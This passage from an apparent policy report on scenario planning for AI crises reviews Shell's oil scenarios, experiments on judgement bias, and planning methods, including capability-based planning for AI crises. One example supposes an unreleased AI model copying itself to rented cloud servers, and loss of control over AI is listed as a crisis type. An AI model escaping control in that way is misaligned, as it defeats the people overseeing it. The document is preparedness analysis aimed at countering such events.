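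| Branches | What follows if she agrees or refuses | Rehearsed options: estimate the cost of each in advance |
| Challenge | The backups contain the altered files | Plans: rewrite the section that relies on backups |

There is little evidence that these features help readers prepare. In *Crafting the "Myths of the Future"*, a dissertation on scenario writing, Coons (2019) noted that the literature offered writers little specific guidance. Much of the evidence comes from practitioners, who more often describe how readers reacted to a scenario than what those readers did next.

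### Why Shell's first scenarios failed

Shell brought in Pierre Wack, a former magazine editor, to win the attention of its most senior executives, according to the Harvard Business Review (2013). He won their attention before he got the company to act. Wack's *Scenarios* (1985) describes three rounds of scenarios his team presented to Shell's managers between 1971 and 1973.

The four scenarios of the first round varied the obvious uncertainties. One continued existing trends, one tripled the tax that oil-producing governments collected, one halved economic growth, and one shifted demand towards coal and nuclear power. They were consistent and covered a wide range, but top managers could do nothing with them. Wack did not think the managers disliked uncertainty, because they regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploring for oil. For those decisions they had geological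 theories, comparisons with similar sites and ways to spread the risk, but they had no basis for judging the uncertainties in the scenarios.

In the second round, in September 1972, Wack's team explained why an oil shortage was coming and what would have to happen to avoid one. Top managers responded by extending scenario planning to more of the company. The next level of managers sat through unusually long meetings and seemed to appreciate them, so the team thought it had convinced many of those managers. But over the following months, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on what they had heard. Wack does not explain how he arrived at that figure, but the episode shows that many managers in an organisation can pay attention to scenarios without preparing for them.

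For the third round, Wack shifted his aim from producing a good document to changing how managers pictured their business. His team told managers in exploration and production that they were about to lose most of their concessions. It told managers in refining, shipping and sales that their industry was about to become a low-growth one, so they could no longer count on a year or two of market growth to make up for any overbuilding. Wack says this set of scenarios succeeded because it addressed managers' deepest concerns, and that later scenarios failed when they didn't address those concerns.

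Wack's explanation is plausible but hard to test. The oil embargo of October 1973 convinced any managers who still doubted, and they had already heard a similar message the year before. Shell also let its national companies make more decisions, which Wack says helped it adjust faster, but he leaves open whether this change began before the embargo. He was also judging his own work 12 years later.

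Shell's failed attempt to warn governments is closer to the problem in AI policy, and it shows that a narrative can be relevant to its readers and still leave them unprepared. After the second round of scenarios, the company told the main oil-consuming countries how a disruption would affect their balance of payments, inflation and use of resources. Those are central concerns of any finance ministry, yet Wack concluded from the discussions that governments would react only after the event. He admitted that his team had not learned how to change governments' thinking.

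### Causes and decisions

Wack's team based its causal chain on each oil producer's interests. Oil companies expected Saudi Arabia to produce 20 million barrels a day by 1985, but in most of the scenarios its government would then have earned more than it could usefully spend, so it had a reason to leave oil in the ground. Iran could spend the money, but its reserves would start to shrink within about five years, which gave it a reason to raise prices. No country had both ample reserves and ample ability to spend the income. Managers could therefore see why supply would tighten without assuming that any producer was hostile to the West.

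This is evidence that a causal chain helps people understand a system, but understanding alone does not prepare them. Readers can also use the chain to look for a step to change. A ministry that knows only that payments have stopped can plan for an outage. If it also knows why the backups failed, it can make that outage less likely. However, longer chains are less likely to happen in full. If each of five steps has an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole chain has only a 33 per cent chance, even though vivid detail tends to make a story seem more likely to readers.

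The evidence about characters mostly concerns trust. Kieslich and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, say that decision-makers take a scenario seriously when it has a plausible story and compelling characters. In their own study, the main characters had to be news consumers, content creators or technology developers. Those roles suit a study of who might suffer harm, but a regulator who wants to prepare also needs a character with a regulator's powers. Calling a character "the finance minister" is enough, without a name or personality, because the office determines what she is allowed to do.

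The Government Office for Science attached "key questions" to its narratives, such as how law enforcement and intelligence services can keep up with AI-enabled attacks. Such a question can start a discussion, but no particular official has to answer it by a set time. In the payment passage, a minister has to answer one question by Thursday afternoon, and her staff can find out this week whether she could.

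### Deadlines and early signs

A scenario can set a deadline for preparation without predicting the date of the event. Shell's 1972 scenarios put the oil disruption in 1975, about two years too late. In the next round, the planners admitted they did not know the date and simulated an oil shock before, during and after an economic downturn. Wack says these simulations led Shell to prepare for a much more serious economic decline than it would otherwise have expected. He rarely links a feature of the scenarios so directly to preparation, though he does not detail what the company did.

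The payment passage could likewise be set at the end of any month. The 30 hours matter more than the date because they depend on when the operator finds the problem and how long banks need to load the payments. If the ministry takes three days to draft a guarantee, it is too slow whether the attack comes in 2028 or 2031.

Signs are most useful when an event has already happened but its effects have not yet arrived. Wack's example is heavy monsoon rain in the upper Ganges basin. Its effects reach Rishikesh, in the foothills of the Himalayas, within two days and the cities downstream a few days later, so people there have time to act.

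A sign is more useful for telling which scenario is arriving if it is common in that scenario and rare in the rest. The Government Office for Science listed turning points in 2025 that might lead to each of its futures. One of those for AI "Wild West" was the appearance on the dark web of easy-to-use AI tools for phishing and identity theft. Officials could watch for such tools, but finding them would not be enough to identify the future that was arriving, because the tools could also appear in several of the other scenarios. Officials also had at most two years to watch for the turning points, since the report dates from January 2024 and all of them fall in 2025.

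### Assumptions and levels of confidence

*Anticipating futures* (Townend, Baden and colleagues, 2025) recommends telling an audience which claims are known facts, which are probable, which rest on judgement and which are speculation. The payment passage uses these four labels. The recommendation comes from a synthesis by University of Southampton academics, who held two workshops, the first with 62 participants. They did not test whether these labels helped readers plan better.

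The labels should mainly affect how a ministry spends its money. The ministry can confirm that all wages go through one operator, so it could justify funding a second way to pay them. A rush to withdraw cash is speculation, which might justify talking to the central bank about banknote stocks but not building a new warehouse. Without labels, a reader may give both claims the same weight because the narrative states them with equal confidence.

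Wack made a similar distinction between "predetermined" events, whose causes had already occurred, and events that were still uncertain. By 1973 his team considered a steep rise in oil prices predetermined, but did not know when it would come, how large it would be or how governments and companies would respond. The team dropped the scenarios in which supply stayed ample.

Shell's most successful set of scenarios was therefore partly a forecast. Managers may have acted because the planners made a firm prediction that soon came true, rather than because they had considered several futures. If so, the case supports non-predictive scenarios less than its fame suggests. Planners writing about AI can seldom be as sure as Wack was about oil, except about things that change slowly, such as the age of a payment system or the time it takes to pass a law.

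### Branches

Branches help readers compare options, but they need to split at a point that matters to the reader. In the payment passage, the branches split at the minister's decision, so her staff can work out what each answer would lead to. If they split according to which criminal group was responsible, the police might find them useful, but the minister would still face the same choice.

Wack also used branches to examine what Shell would lose by preparing too early. In two "phantom" scenarios, which the planners considered illusions, the oil disruption came 5 years late in one and 15 years late in the other. A new oil facility typically took 5 years to bring into service and 15 to pay off. A manager thinking of cancelling a refinery could estimate how much Shell would regret the decision if demand kept growing for that long. A finance ministry could likewise estimate how much it would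 regret preparing a second payment route that nobody needs until 2040.

Too many scenarios defeat the purpose of preparing readers. Wack thought his six scenarios of 1972 were far too many, and regretted that they had no names to convey what drove each one. His second article, also called *Scenarios* (1985), opens with another futurist's six scenarios, which he found beautifully written but "impenetrable" for managers.

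### Ghost scenarios and other challenges to the reader

Many Shell managers assumed that the oil business would keep expanding. Wack's team wrote a scenario in which they were right, which Wack called "three miracles", and listed what it would require. Saudi Arabia would have to produce 24 million barrels a day, Africa 13 million, and Alaska and Canada 6 million. Shell's own exploration staff gave each oil region about a 30 per cent chance of having the necessary reserves, so the chance that three independent regions would all have them was below 3 per cent. Producers would also have to pump oil for money they could not use, and no war or accident could interrupt supply.

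Wack credited such challenges with winning top management's attention. But they came in the second round, and at most a third of decision centres acted after it, so a successful challenge was not enough to make most of them act. Wack also advised including one scenario that matches what managers already expect, because they tend to reject a set in which every future looks unfamiliar.

Researchers at Oxford have built a method around the future that an organisation's current strategy takes for granted, often without anyone having written it down. *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, calls this future the "ghost scenario". Planners identify the assumptions in it, choose a few that matter most to the decision-makers, and then write plausible futures in which those assumptions fail.

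Ramirez and colleagues describe two companies that used the method. At one of them, the Finnish food company Fazer, planners interviewed senior managers and listed 15 shared assumptions, many about supplies of raw materials. The company had treated climate change mainly as a reason to cut its emissions. One of the new scenarios described a future in which such countermeasures failed and the crops Fazer depends on suffered, which turned the discussion towards its suppliers.

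Unum Limited, a British provider of employee benefits, began its scenario work with its executives' views of the future. Workshop participants received cards with opposing claims, for example that AI creates high-skilled jobs or that it displaces many workers, and mapped events that could lead to each outcome by 2040. The final set consisted of the ghost scenario and three alternatives, which differed in how AI affected demand for workers and how far the government intervened.

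Ramirez and colleagues report that the scenarios led Fazer's managers to question basic parts of their business model and gave Unum a clearer view of how uncertainties might affect its strategy. These are changes in thinking, and the article does not identify an investment or plan that either company changed as a result. Two of its four authors work for the companies. Senior managers at both companies helped choose which assumptions to test, so an assumption that none of them wanted to question could have gone untested.

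The method still seems well suited to government, because ministries write down many of their assumptions. An outsider could read the finance ministry's emergency plan, find the line about restoring payments within four hours and ask what would make it false. This is an easy way to find a challenge that concerns the work of the narrative's readers.

### Absorption in a story

Townend and colleagues argue that a narrative about the future works by placing readers inside that future or helping them see where they stand in relation to it. They also warn that a good narrative does not guarantee success, and that other people can distort it once it is public.

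*The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000), by the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock, reports four experiments on "transportation", their term for a reader's absorption in a story. The more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs agreed with the story and the fewer false notes they noticed in it. Labelling the story as fact or fiction generally made no difference.

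These findings concern persuasion. Absorption may keep busy officials reading to the end, but it may also keep them from noticing when a step in the story makes no sense. As a precaution, a colleague can read the scenario a second time only to look for weak steps. Unum's planners showed their executives a three-minute AI-generated video of each future and found that it encouraged discussion and left less room for misunderstanding than text. That shared understanding is useful, but the story may still contain weak steps.

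A public engagement exercise on the UK scenarios showed that people can find one kind of future, good or bad, easier to picture than the other. The research company Thinks recruited 32 people with varied backgrounds and opinions about AI from three locations. Each attended two workshops, one in person and one online. In the first, they ranked safety, capability, use and constraints by importance, discussed summaries of the five scenarios, and then reconsidered their ranking. In the second, they reviewed the main risks and opportunities and discussed who should do what about them.

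Participants who were shown the Government Office for Science's scenarios found risks easier to imagine and describe than opportunities. They worried about mass unemployment, crime and inequality, and they put safety ahead of capability. Their favourite scenario was AI Disappoints, in which, one participant said, "society is still here, and jobs are still here". The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its scenarios emphasised risks, which probably influenced the result, although the facilitators reminded participants of this emphasis throughout. Participants had also expressed more concern than excitement before they saw the scenarios.

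The study was small and quick, and it had no comparison group that read more balanced scenarios. It also recorded the reactions of members of the public, not what officials prepared. Still, when participants did name opportunities, they often used examples from the material they were given, such as faster medical research or AI that orders the shopping. A writer who describes attacks in detail but benefits only as "higher productivity" should expect readers to remember the attacks. The same features can make a benefit concrete. For example, a scenario could give a health minister until June to decide whether to buy an AI system that reads scans, and specify that hospitals need a year to train staff before patients benefit.

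### The cost in reading time

The payment passage has 197 words, compared with 7 in the sentence it replaces. At 240 words a minute, it takes about 50 seconds to read instead of two. That is little time for one decision, but a set of five scenarios with four such decisions each would take more than 16 minutes to read, before anyone had discussed or checked anything. The Government Office for Science kept its narratives short because, it argued, describing the full range of AI systems, uses and experiences in each future would make the scenarios useless to policymakers.

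Different readers can read different parts of the passage. The minister needs the decision, the deadline and the two branches, which together take up about half of it. The payments team needs the causal chain, and the lawyers need the exact terms of the banks' offer. If the text still has to be shorter, the writer should cut scenery, dialogue and characters who decide nothing before cutting the deadline.

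Finding the right challenge takes far more time than reading about it. Fazer put 20 senior staff in a two-day workshop, a total of 40 working days before any follow-up. It also learned that people too easily set scenarios aside unless they are part of existing strategy reviews, and it expected each of its businesses to respond to the scenarios in those reviews. *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Phadnis, 2025) likewise finds that many organisations fail to carry the lessons of scenarios into their strategic decisions. A finance ministry could attach the payment passage to the annual review of its emergency plan, where an official must already approve the line about backups.

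## What experiments show about scenarios and judgement

A finance minister who reads the story of the payment attack may accept that more things could go wrong than she had assumed, which is what scenario writers hope for. She may also start to think that this particular attack is likely, although the story contains no evidence of that. Researchers have found both effects in experiments, but they measured people's beliefs, confidence or recommendations, not their preparation.

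### Why a longer story can seem likelier

In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The two events together cannot be more probable than the suspension alone, because every future with both events includes the suspension. But the second group's average estimate was more than three times as high as the first group's.

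The same pattern appeared in a question about oil, and among 245 Canadian students who estimated the risk of a flood:

| Respondents | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US and USSR suspend relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and US and USSR suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |
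| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people: 3.1% |

These averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. Judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone is a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

The probability of a whole story is the chance of its first step multiplied by the chance of each later step, given the steps before it. If a story has ten steps and each is 80 per cent likely given the ones before, its probability is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. For the story to have even a 50 per cent chance, each step would have to be about 93 per cent likely. A reader who finds each step convincing can easily come away thinking that the ending is probable.

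Planners can use the same arithmetic to decide which steps in a story to prepare for. The first three steps all happen in 51 per cent of cases, and all ten happen in only 11 per cent, so a measure that helps at the third step is more likely to be useful than one that helps only at the tenth.

The 11 per cent also covers only one route to the ending. Suppose four other routes lead to the same ending with a 5 per cent chance each, and no two of the five can happen together. The ending then has a probability of about 31 per cent. A critic who finds a weak step in the story has shown that this route is unlikely, but the minister may still need a plan for the ending.

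### Causes and motives

Added detail has more effect on judgements of probability when it explains the outcome. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Fifty-eight per cent wrongly chose the second. Only 29 per cent of another 90 students made the same mistake when the age was that of a different man from the survey.

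Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are to happen together. A diplomatic break seems quite likely after an invasion, and this raises people's estimate of the chance that both will happen.

Motives can have a similar effect. Another group of students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked the possible findings by likelihood. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23 per cent ranked it above his being a drug addict. This rose to 50 per cent when the option added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. The motive had to be plausible but not so obvious that readers would already have thought of it.

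The causes and motives that make a scenario useful for planning are also the details most likely to make its ending seem more probable than it is.

### Two objections to the conjunction experiments

Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. Those who read the short version may not have thought of an invasion of Poland. If so, their estimate may have been too low, and the scenario gave the other group a useful reminder. The experiment shows that different descriptions of an event can lead professionals to give inconsistent figures, though it cannot show which group was closer to the truth. A ministry should therefore be wary of any probability people give just after reading one story.

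Some psychologists also argue that people take "probable" in everyday speech to mean roughly "plausible", and that the longer description really is more plausible. This may explain part of the effect, but people also made the mistake in a game that did not use the word. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence they chose from a list came up in 20 rolls of a die. One sequence was the same as a shorter one on the list but with an extra roll at the start, so it could win only if the shorter one also won. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 per cent bet on the longer sequence.

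The wording of a question can reduce the error considerably. When students estimated percentages of men in the health survey, 65 per cent gave a higher figure for men over 55 who had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. When students estimated how many men out of 100 were in each group, 25 per cent made the error. The rate fell to 11 per cent among students who first estimated how many of the 100 men were over 55.

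A ministry could use this format by asking officials to picture 100 futures that start from today's position. Officials would say in how many of them attackers disrupt wage payments, and then in how many of those the backups also fail. The improvement might be smaller, because 100 futures are harder to picture than 100 men.

### Imagining an outcome

Imagining a single outcome can make it seem more likely, even without a detailed story. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined Carter winning thought him more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did.

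In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had just won the championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely than those who imagined a bad one to predict an invitation to a major post-season game, but they did not predict a better season record. Students who also had to explain the imagined event gave much the same answers as those who only imagined it. Carroll compared people who had imagined opposite outcomes, so the results don't show how far either group's views had changed.

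Kitzmann and Mistele point out in *The Availability Heuristic* that the students knew the events were hypothetical. A reader of a non-predictive scenario can likewise understand a notice that the story is not a forecast and still come away thinking its events are more likely. Imagining the same event repeatedly can strengthen the effect, which is a reason for officials to vary the details when they rehearse.

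Kahneman and Tversky used the term "simulation heuristic" for judging how likely an event is by how easily one can imagine it happening. Ease of imagining affects practical decisions too. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors read about a murder suspect whose DNA matched the evidence. When they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match, they gave more weight to his claim that the match was a coincidence.

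Trying to think of more examples of something can make it seem less likely. Kitzmann and Mistele describe a study in which Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions when they had been assertive. Those who recalled six rated themselves as more assertive, apparently because the others had struggled to reach twelve. Similarly, an official who struggles to write a sixth scenario in which the payment system fails might mistake her lack of ideas for evidence that the system is safe.

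### Probabilities that add up to more than one

Working through several scenarios can lead people to judge each one more likely. In a 2005 book on expert political judgement, the psychologist Philip Tetlock described exercises in which experts explored different possible futures and then estimated their probabilities. The futures were mutually exclusive, so the probabilities should have added up to no more than one, but they added up to more.

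The exercise also made the experts less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. According to Econlib (2006), an economics website, the experts most prone to this were "foxes", Tetlock's term for those who draw on many ideas. His "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, dismissed the odd scenarios and so avoided the error. Elsewhere in the book, foxes were the better forecasters. The open-mindedness that scenario planners want to encourage can therefore make forecasts less accurate.

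Suppose an official thinks AI progress has a 40 per cent chance of reaching a plateau, a 35 per cent chance of continuing steadily and a 25 per cent chance of becoming rapid. After a day of scenario work, she gives figures of 50, 45 and 40 per cent, which sum to 135. Dividing each figure by 1.35 brings the total back to 100 but does not remove the effect of the most vivid story, because rapid progress now has about 30 per cent instead of 25. If she had read only about rapid progress, nobody would have asked for the other two figures, and no one would have noticed the excess.

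### Confidence ranges

People are often too sure of their estimates. An official might say she is 90 per cent sure that the country will need between 100 and 300 AI evaluators in 2030. Across many such estimates, the true figure should fall outside the range about one time in ten, but for most people it does so more often.

In 1993, Schoemaker published two experiments on whether scenarios correct this. His MBA students chose strategic issues and estimated quantities such as profit margins and market shares. After using scenarios, they gave wider ranges. He had no control group, so thinking about the same question twice might have had a similar effect.

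Schoemaker also tested whether his subjects' beliefs were coherent, and he concluded that scenarios use one bias to counteract another. Because of the conjunction fallacy, a detailed account of an extreme outcome makes it seem more likely than it should, and people then widen an estimated range that was too narrow. But the two errors may not be the same size, and a range that was already wide enough would become too wide.

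Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite in 1996, in an experiment that did have a control group. Psychology undergraduates forecast quantities such as the world's population and the murder rate in Chicago fifty years ahead. Those who had used one or more scenarios were more confident than those who had used none. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues suggest that the control group or the subjects' familiarity with the task might explain why the results differ. The MBA students were probably more familiar with profit margins than the undergraduates were with murder rates.

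In a more recent experiment, scenarios had no benefit for confidence and did some harm to accuracy. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, gave 68 business students twenty weeks of sales figures for each of six phones and tablets. The students forecast the next week's demand, estimated the chance that demand would fall within 5 per cent of their forecast, and decided how many units to make. One group saw only the sales figures, while the other two also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product, written in mild or strong terms.

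The researchers had generated the sales at random around an average of 125 units, so they knew the best forecast:

| Group | Average error (units) |
|---|---|
| No scenarios | 16.9 |
| Mild scenarios | 24.3 |
| Strong scenarios | 23.4 |

Standard forecasting software had an average error of 10.7 on the same data. The scenarios also led to worse production decisions and did not reduce overconfidence. The students' answers implied that sales typically varied from their average by about 5 or 6 units, when the true standard deviation was 12.5 units for some products and 25 for the others.

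Goodwin and colleagues think the students picked the scenario that matched the latest sales figure. If sales had just risen by chance, the best case seemed to confirm a trend, and the students discounted the worst case. Including both the best and worst cases therefore did not make people weigh both.

The design was somewhat biased against scenarios because the researchers drew the sales figures from a fixed random process, so paying attention to the stories could only make a forecast worse. A planner facing a new technology may have no such record of past figures, and a scenario could then contain information that the data lack. The finding applies best to short-term forecasts with good data, where a ministry would have little reason to use scenarios.

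### Framing and the quality of decisions

Scenarios may also reduce framing bias, the tendency to judge the same choice differently depending on how it is presented. An official might approve an AI system described as deciding 95 per cent of benefit claims correctly, but reject the same system if it is described as getting 5 per cent wrong. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced this bias. It also had a more positive effect on decision quality than the usual tools of strategic planning.

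The result on framing is more useful than the improvement in decision quality, which Phadnis and colleagues describe as self-reported. People may think better of a decision because they used a thorough method to reach it. Reducing framing bias would help a minister who hears about an AI policy first from a company and then from its critics, although the minister could respond consistently to both descriptions and still choose the wrong policy.

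### The freight-planning experiments

Most of these studies used students, whose choices had no consequences outside the classroom. Phadnis and colleagues instead studied people who knew the subject, at workshops run for three US transport bodies: a state department of transportation, an ocean port and a federal agency. The participants included company executives, government planners and academics. They judged real options for roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years, and the organisers told them the agency would consider their views.

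Each workshop lasted a day and followed the same sequence:

1. A few days beforehand, the experts said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, keeping a similar mix of organisations in each group. The experts read their scenario before the workshop.
3. In the morning, each group watched a video of its scenario and discussed it. Every expert then divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful they would be in that future, and vetoed between one and three as wasteful.
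4. The experts answered the original questions again.
5. In the afternoon, everyone saw all the scenarios and compared the groups' results, looking for investments that were useful in most futures and wasteful in none.
6. The experts answered the questions a final time.

After working with one scenario, the experts tended to shift their judgements of investments to fit it. At the port, they changed 288 of 404 judgements. Of all the changed judgements, 47 per cent became more favourable and 53 per cent less favourable. Where the group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63 per cent of the changed judgements became more favourable. Where it had found an investment wasteful, 69 per cent became less favourable. The questions were about the next 30 years in general, but the experts answered partly as if their scenario would happen.

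The workshops had no comparison group that worked without scenarios, so some of the 288 changes may have come from experts answering the same question differently on another day, or from hearing one another's arguments. Those explanations less easily account for judgements that moved in opposite directions depending on the scenario. The experts' own votes also helped decide which investments counted as useful, which is a separate weakness. Someone who had just given a rail line 30 points might recommend it on the questionnaire to be consistent.

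In the state workshop, experts changed 36 per cent of the judgements they had held with the highest confidence and about 73 per cent of the rest. Part of this gap comes from the scale, because someone who already supported a project with complete certainty could not record a more favourable view. The gap may also mean that scenarios have the least effect on the officials whose assumptions most need testing.

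The experts' average confidence barely changed after they had seen all the scenarios. At the port it went from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent, although the experts changed 198 of 285 judgements. The scenarios made them more sure of some investments and less sure of others, and these changes nearly cancelled out in the average. A ministry that asks its staff only whether they feel more confident can therefore miss a lot of rethinking.

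The third workshop tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexible plans. Its 27 experts chose among four ways to fund each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, from approving specific projects (the least flexible) to setting money aside without naming any projects (the most flexible). Support for the least flexible option fell from 65 to 50 per cent. Support for the second most flexible option rose from 12 to 23 per cent, and for the most flexible from 7 to 11 per cent.

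Of the three results, this one is the most relevant to preparation, because an agency that has not committed its money can respond when conditions change. The result is less certain than the reported significance test indicates, because the test treated 351 answers from 27 people as independent. The questionnaire also described how flexible each option was, which may have hinted at the answer the researchers expected. Even so, half the recommendations were for the least flexible option. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the experts may have thought American infrastructure was in such poor condition that the work could not wait.

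### Why the findings differ

In 2026, Abdelwahed and colleagues still described the evidence as mixed on whether scenario planning counters bias. Some of the disagreement comes from the questions researchers asked. The same change of mind can show up as a wider range if they ask for a range, or as an inflated probability if they ask for a probability.

Suppose the official who was 90 per cent sure that the country would need between 100 and 300 AI evaluators, and who saw a 5 per cent chance of needing more, reads a vivid story of rapid progress and raises that chance to 20 per cent. Her 90 per cent range now needs a higher upper limit, perhaps 600. A researcher who asked for her range would report that the scenario had made her less overconfident, while one who asked for the probability of needing more than 300 evaluators would report that it had inflated her estimate. Neither could tell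 from her answers whether she had become more accurate, because that depends on whether the true chance was closer to 5 or to 20 per cent.

The number of scenarios also matters, but adding more does not reliably help. A single scenario shifted the freight experts' judgements towards the investments that suited it, and something similar may happen in companies. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* reports that one scenario, "Brave New World", which described a deregulated, globalised market, convinced managers at the delivery company UPS to invest in retail locations. An investment that does well in that future might do badly in others, which is why the freight experts compared results across scenarios in the afternoon.

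However, Tetlock's experts became less accurate after exploring several futures, and the students who read a best and a worst case seem to have ignored whichever one didn't fit. Several scenarios help only if people keep all of them in mind when they answer. A facilitator could ask officials to defend a policy in the scenario they find least convincing, and to give probabilities for all the scenarios at once so that the total is visible.

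It is less clear whether writing a scenario affects people differently from reading one. Writers have to search for causes, which might help them notice weak steps or make the scenario feel more convincing. Carroll's students gave similar answers whether or not they had to explain the event they imagined, but explaining an election result is a much smaller task than building a scenario. A better test would randomly assign some officials to write a scenario and others to read the finished text, then ask both groups the same questions.

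Training may reduce the harm. In a large forecasting tournament, the organisers taught some participants to develop scenarios and others to reason about probabilities, in less than an hour a year. Collins's *Better forecasting* says the scenario training covered assumptions, drivers, and best and worst cases. It also taught people to make their probabilities add up to 100 per cent, the check that Tetlock's experts failed. Collins sees limited evidence that teaching people about their biases improves decisions, but considers the tournament's training a rare exception. That verdict covers both kinds of training, so it doesn't show how much the scenario training contributed. Still, checking that probabilities add up takes almost no effort, and any ministry that asks for probabilities after a scenario workshop should do it.

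### From judgement to action

*Overcoming strategic persistence* reports a laboratory study of what people did after using scenarios, as well as what they thought. Participants played a strategy game over several rounds and had to abandon their original strategy to succeed. Those who analysed multiple scenarios were better at changing strategy. The scenarios worked indirectly, by helping players believe in a new strategy, and the effect depended on how well the players had been doing before.

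Unlike players in a game, officials often cannot change strategy as soon as they decide to, and none of the experiments tested whether scenarios help people obtain the powers and resources they lack. The judgement experiments were also about subjects such as elections, phones and freight, not advanced AI, so their results are only a rough guide to how officials would react to AI scenarios.

Researchers could test directly whether scenarios prepare decision-makers. They might randomly assign half of a group of public agencies to read the payment story and the other half to read a plain list of the same risks. Three months later, they could check which agencies had arranged backups and obtained the legal authority to act, and then run a surprise drill. The drill should use a different kind of attack from the one in the story, because an agency that can handle only the attack it read about has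 treated the scenario as a forecast.

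## From scenario to plan: exercises and whether preparation follows

Staff at a finance ministry may believe the payment scenario and still have no plan. Officials can turn the scenario into a plan by stress-testing a policy, working back from a goal, setting triggers for action, or listing what the government must be able to do. Many also rehearse their response in exercises. The best evidence on whether exercises lead to preparation comes from pandemic exercises, because a real pandemic followed them.

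### Testing a policy, working backwards and setting triggers

In a stress test, officials start with an existing plan. They define success, such as restoring payments within four hours, then walk the plan through each scenario and mark the step where it first fails. In the payment story, the plan fails when staff restore backups containing the altered account numbers. After changing the plan, officials have to run it through every scenario again, including those it passed before. Offline backups would survive the attack, but if staff need 12 hours to load them, the ministry would miss its four-hour target after an ordinary power cut.

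In backcasting, officials describe the situation they want on a stated date, then work backward through the steps needed to reach it until they find one they can start now. Suppose the ministry wants a second way of paying wages by 1 March 2028. The final drill takes two months, the contract with a second operator takes nine, and the law that allows the contract takes a year. Done in sequence, these steps take 23 months, so the bill should have gone to parliament in April 2026. The ministry can accept a later date, or it can negotiate the contract while parliament debates the bill, which shortens the work to 14 months and moves the start to January 2027.

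A trigger lets officials postpone an expensive measure without forgetting about it. They choose an observable event and a threshold, then name who measures it, who must respond and how quickly. The ministry might agree that if the central bank confirms three attacks on smaller payment firms within six months, the head of payments has five working days to decide whether to activate the second operator. A threshold of one attack would give earlier warning but more false alarms.

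Agreeing on who does the measuring is especially important when the trigger concerns AI. Some developers have made "if-then commitments" to apply stated safeguards to any model that reaches a stated level of danger. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that the published thresholds differ substantially between developers and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. They also warn that disputes over a threshold can block action altogether, as has happened in climate negotiations.

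### Listing what a government must be able to do

A ministry that writes a separate plan for every scenario will soon have more plans than it can maintain. Defence and homeland-security planners instead list the capabilities their scenarios require and look for those that many scenarios share. Mengesha and colleagues apply this method to AI crises, arguing that it is easier to define what a government would have to do than to rank the risks. For example, if an unreleased AI model copied itself to rented cloud computers, officials could work out who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal power would let that agency shut the model down. They could do this without estimating how likely such an event is.

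Their method has six steps:

1. **Choose the types of crisis.** The team chose loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats.
2. **Build a varied set of scenarios.** Each type has three yes-or-no factors. For cyber threats, these are whether somebody intends the harm, whether only a few actors have the AI capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. If several published scenarios fit the same combination, the team prefers the more severe one.
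3. **List the capabilities.** Each combines an action with a target, such as "contain" with "deployed AI systems". The team listed 65.
4. **Find the moment to act.** Raters go through the scenario's timeline until the need has arisen, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the action could still reach its target.
5. **Rate each capability in each scenario.** Raters judge whether it applies, whether the response would fail without it, and whether a competent government could improvise it in time. They also give scores from 1 to 3 for its effectiveness and for the harm it would do to others.
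6. **Apply a decision rule.** The rule picks out the capabilities that meet its conditions in the most scenarios.

Four types with eight combinations each should give 32 scenarios, but Mengesha and colleagues report 28 in one place and 29 in another. If each combination has at most one scenario, three or four combinations would have none.

The payment story shows why step 4 matters. If the AI company cut off the attackers' agents on Wednesday morning, it would do little for that month's wages, because the files would already contain the wrong account numbers. The same action on Monday could have prevented the crisis, but no one would have known about the attack then.

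Mengesha and colleagues compare five decision rules:

| Rule | A capability counts in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It applies, helps at least partly and does no severe harm |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm |
| Do-no-harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and has no substitute |
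| Worst-case | It meets the load-bearing conditions and the scenario threatens human existence |

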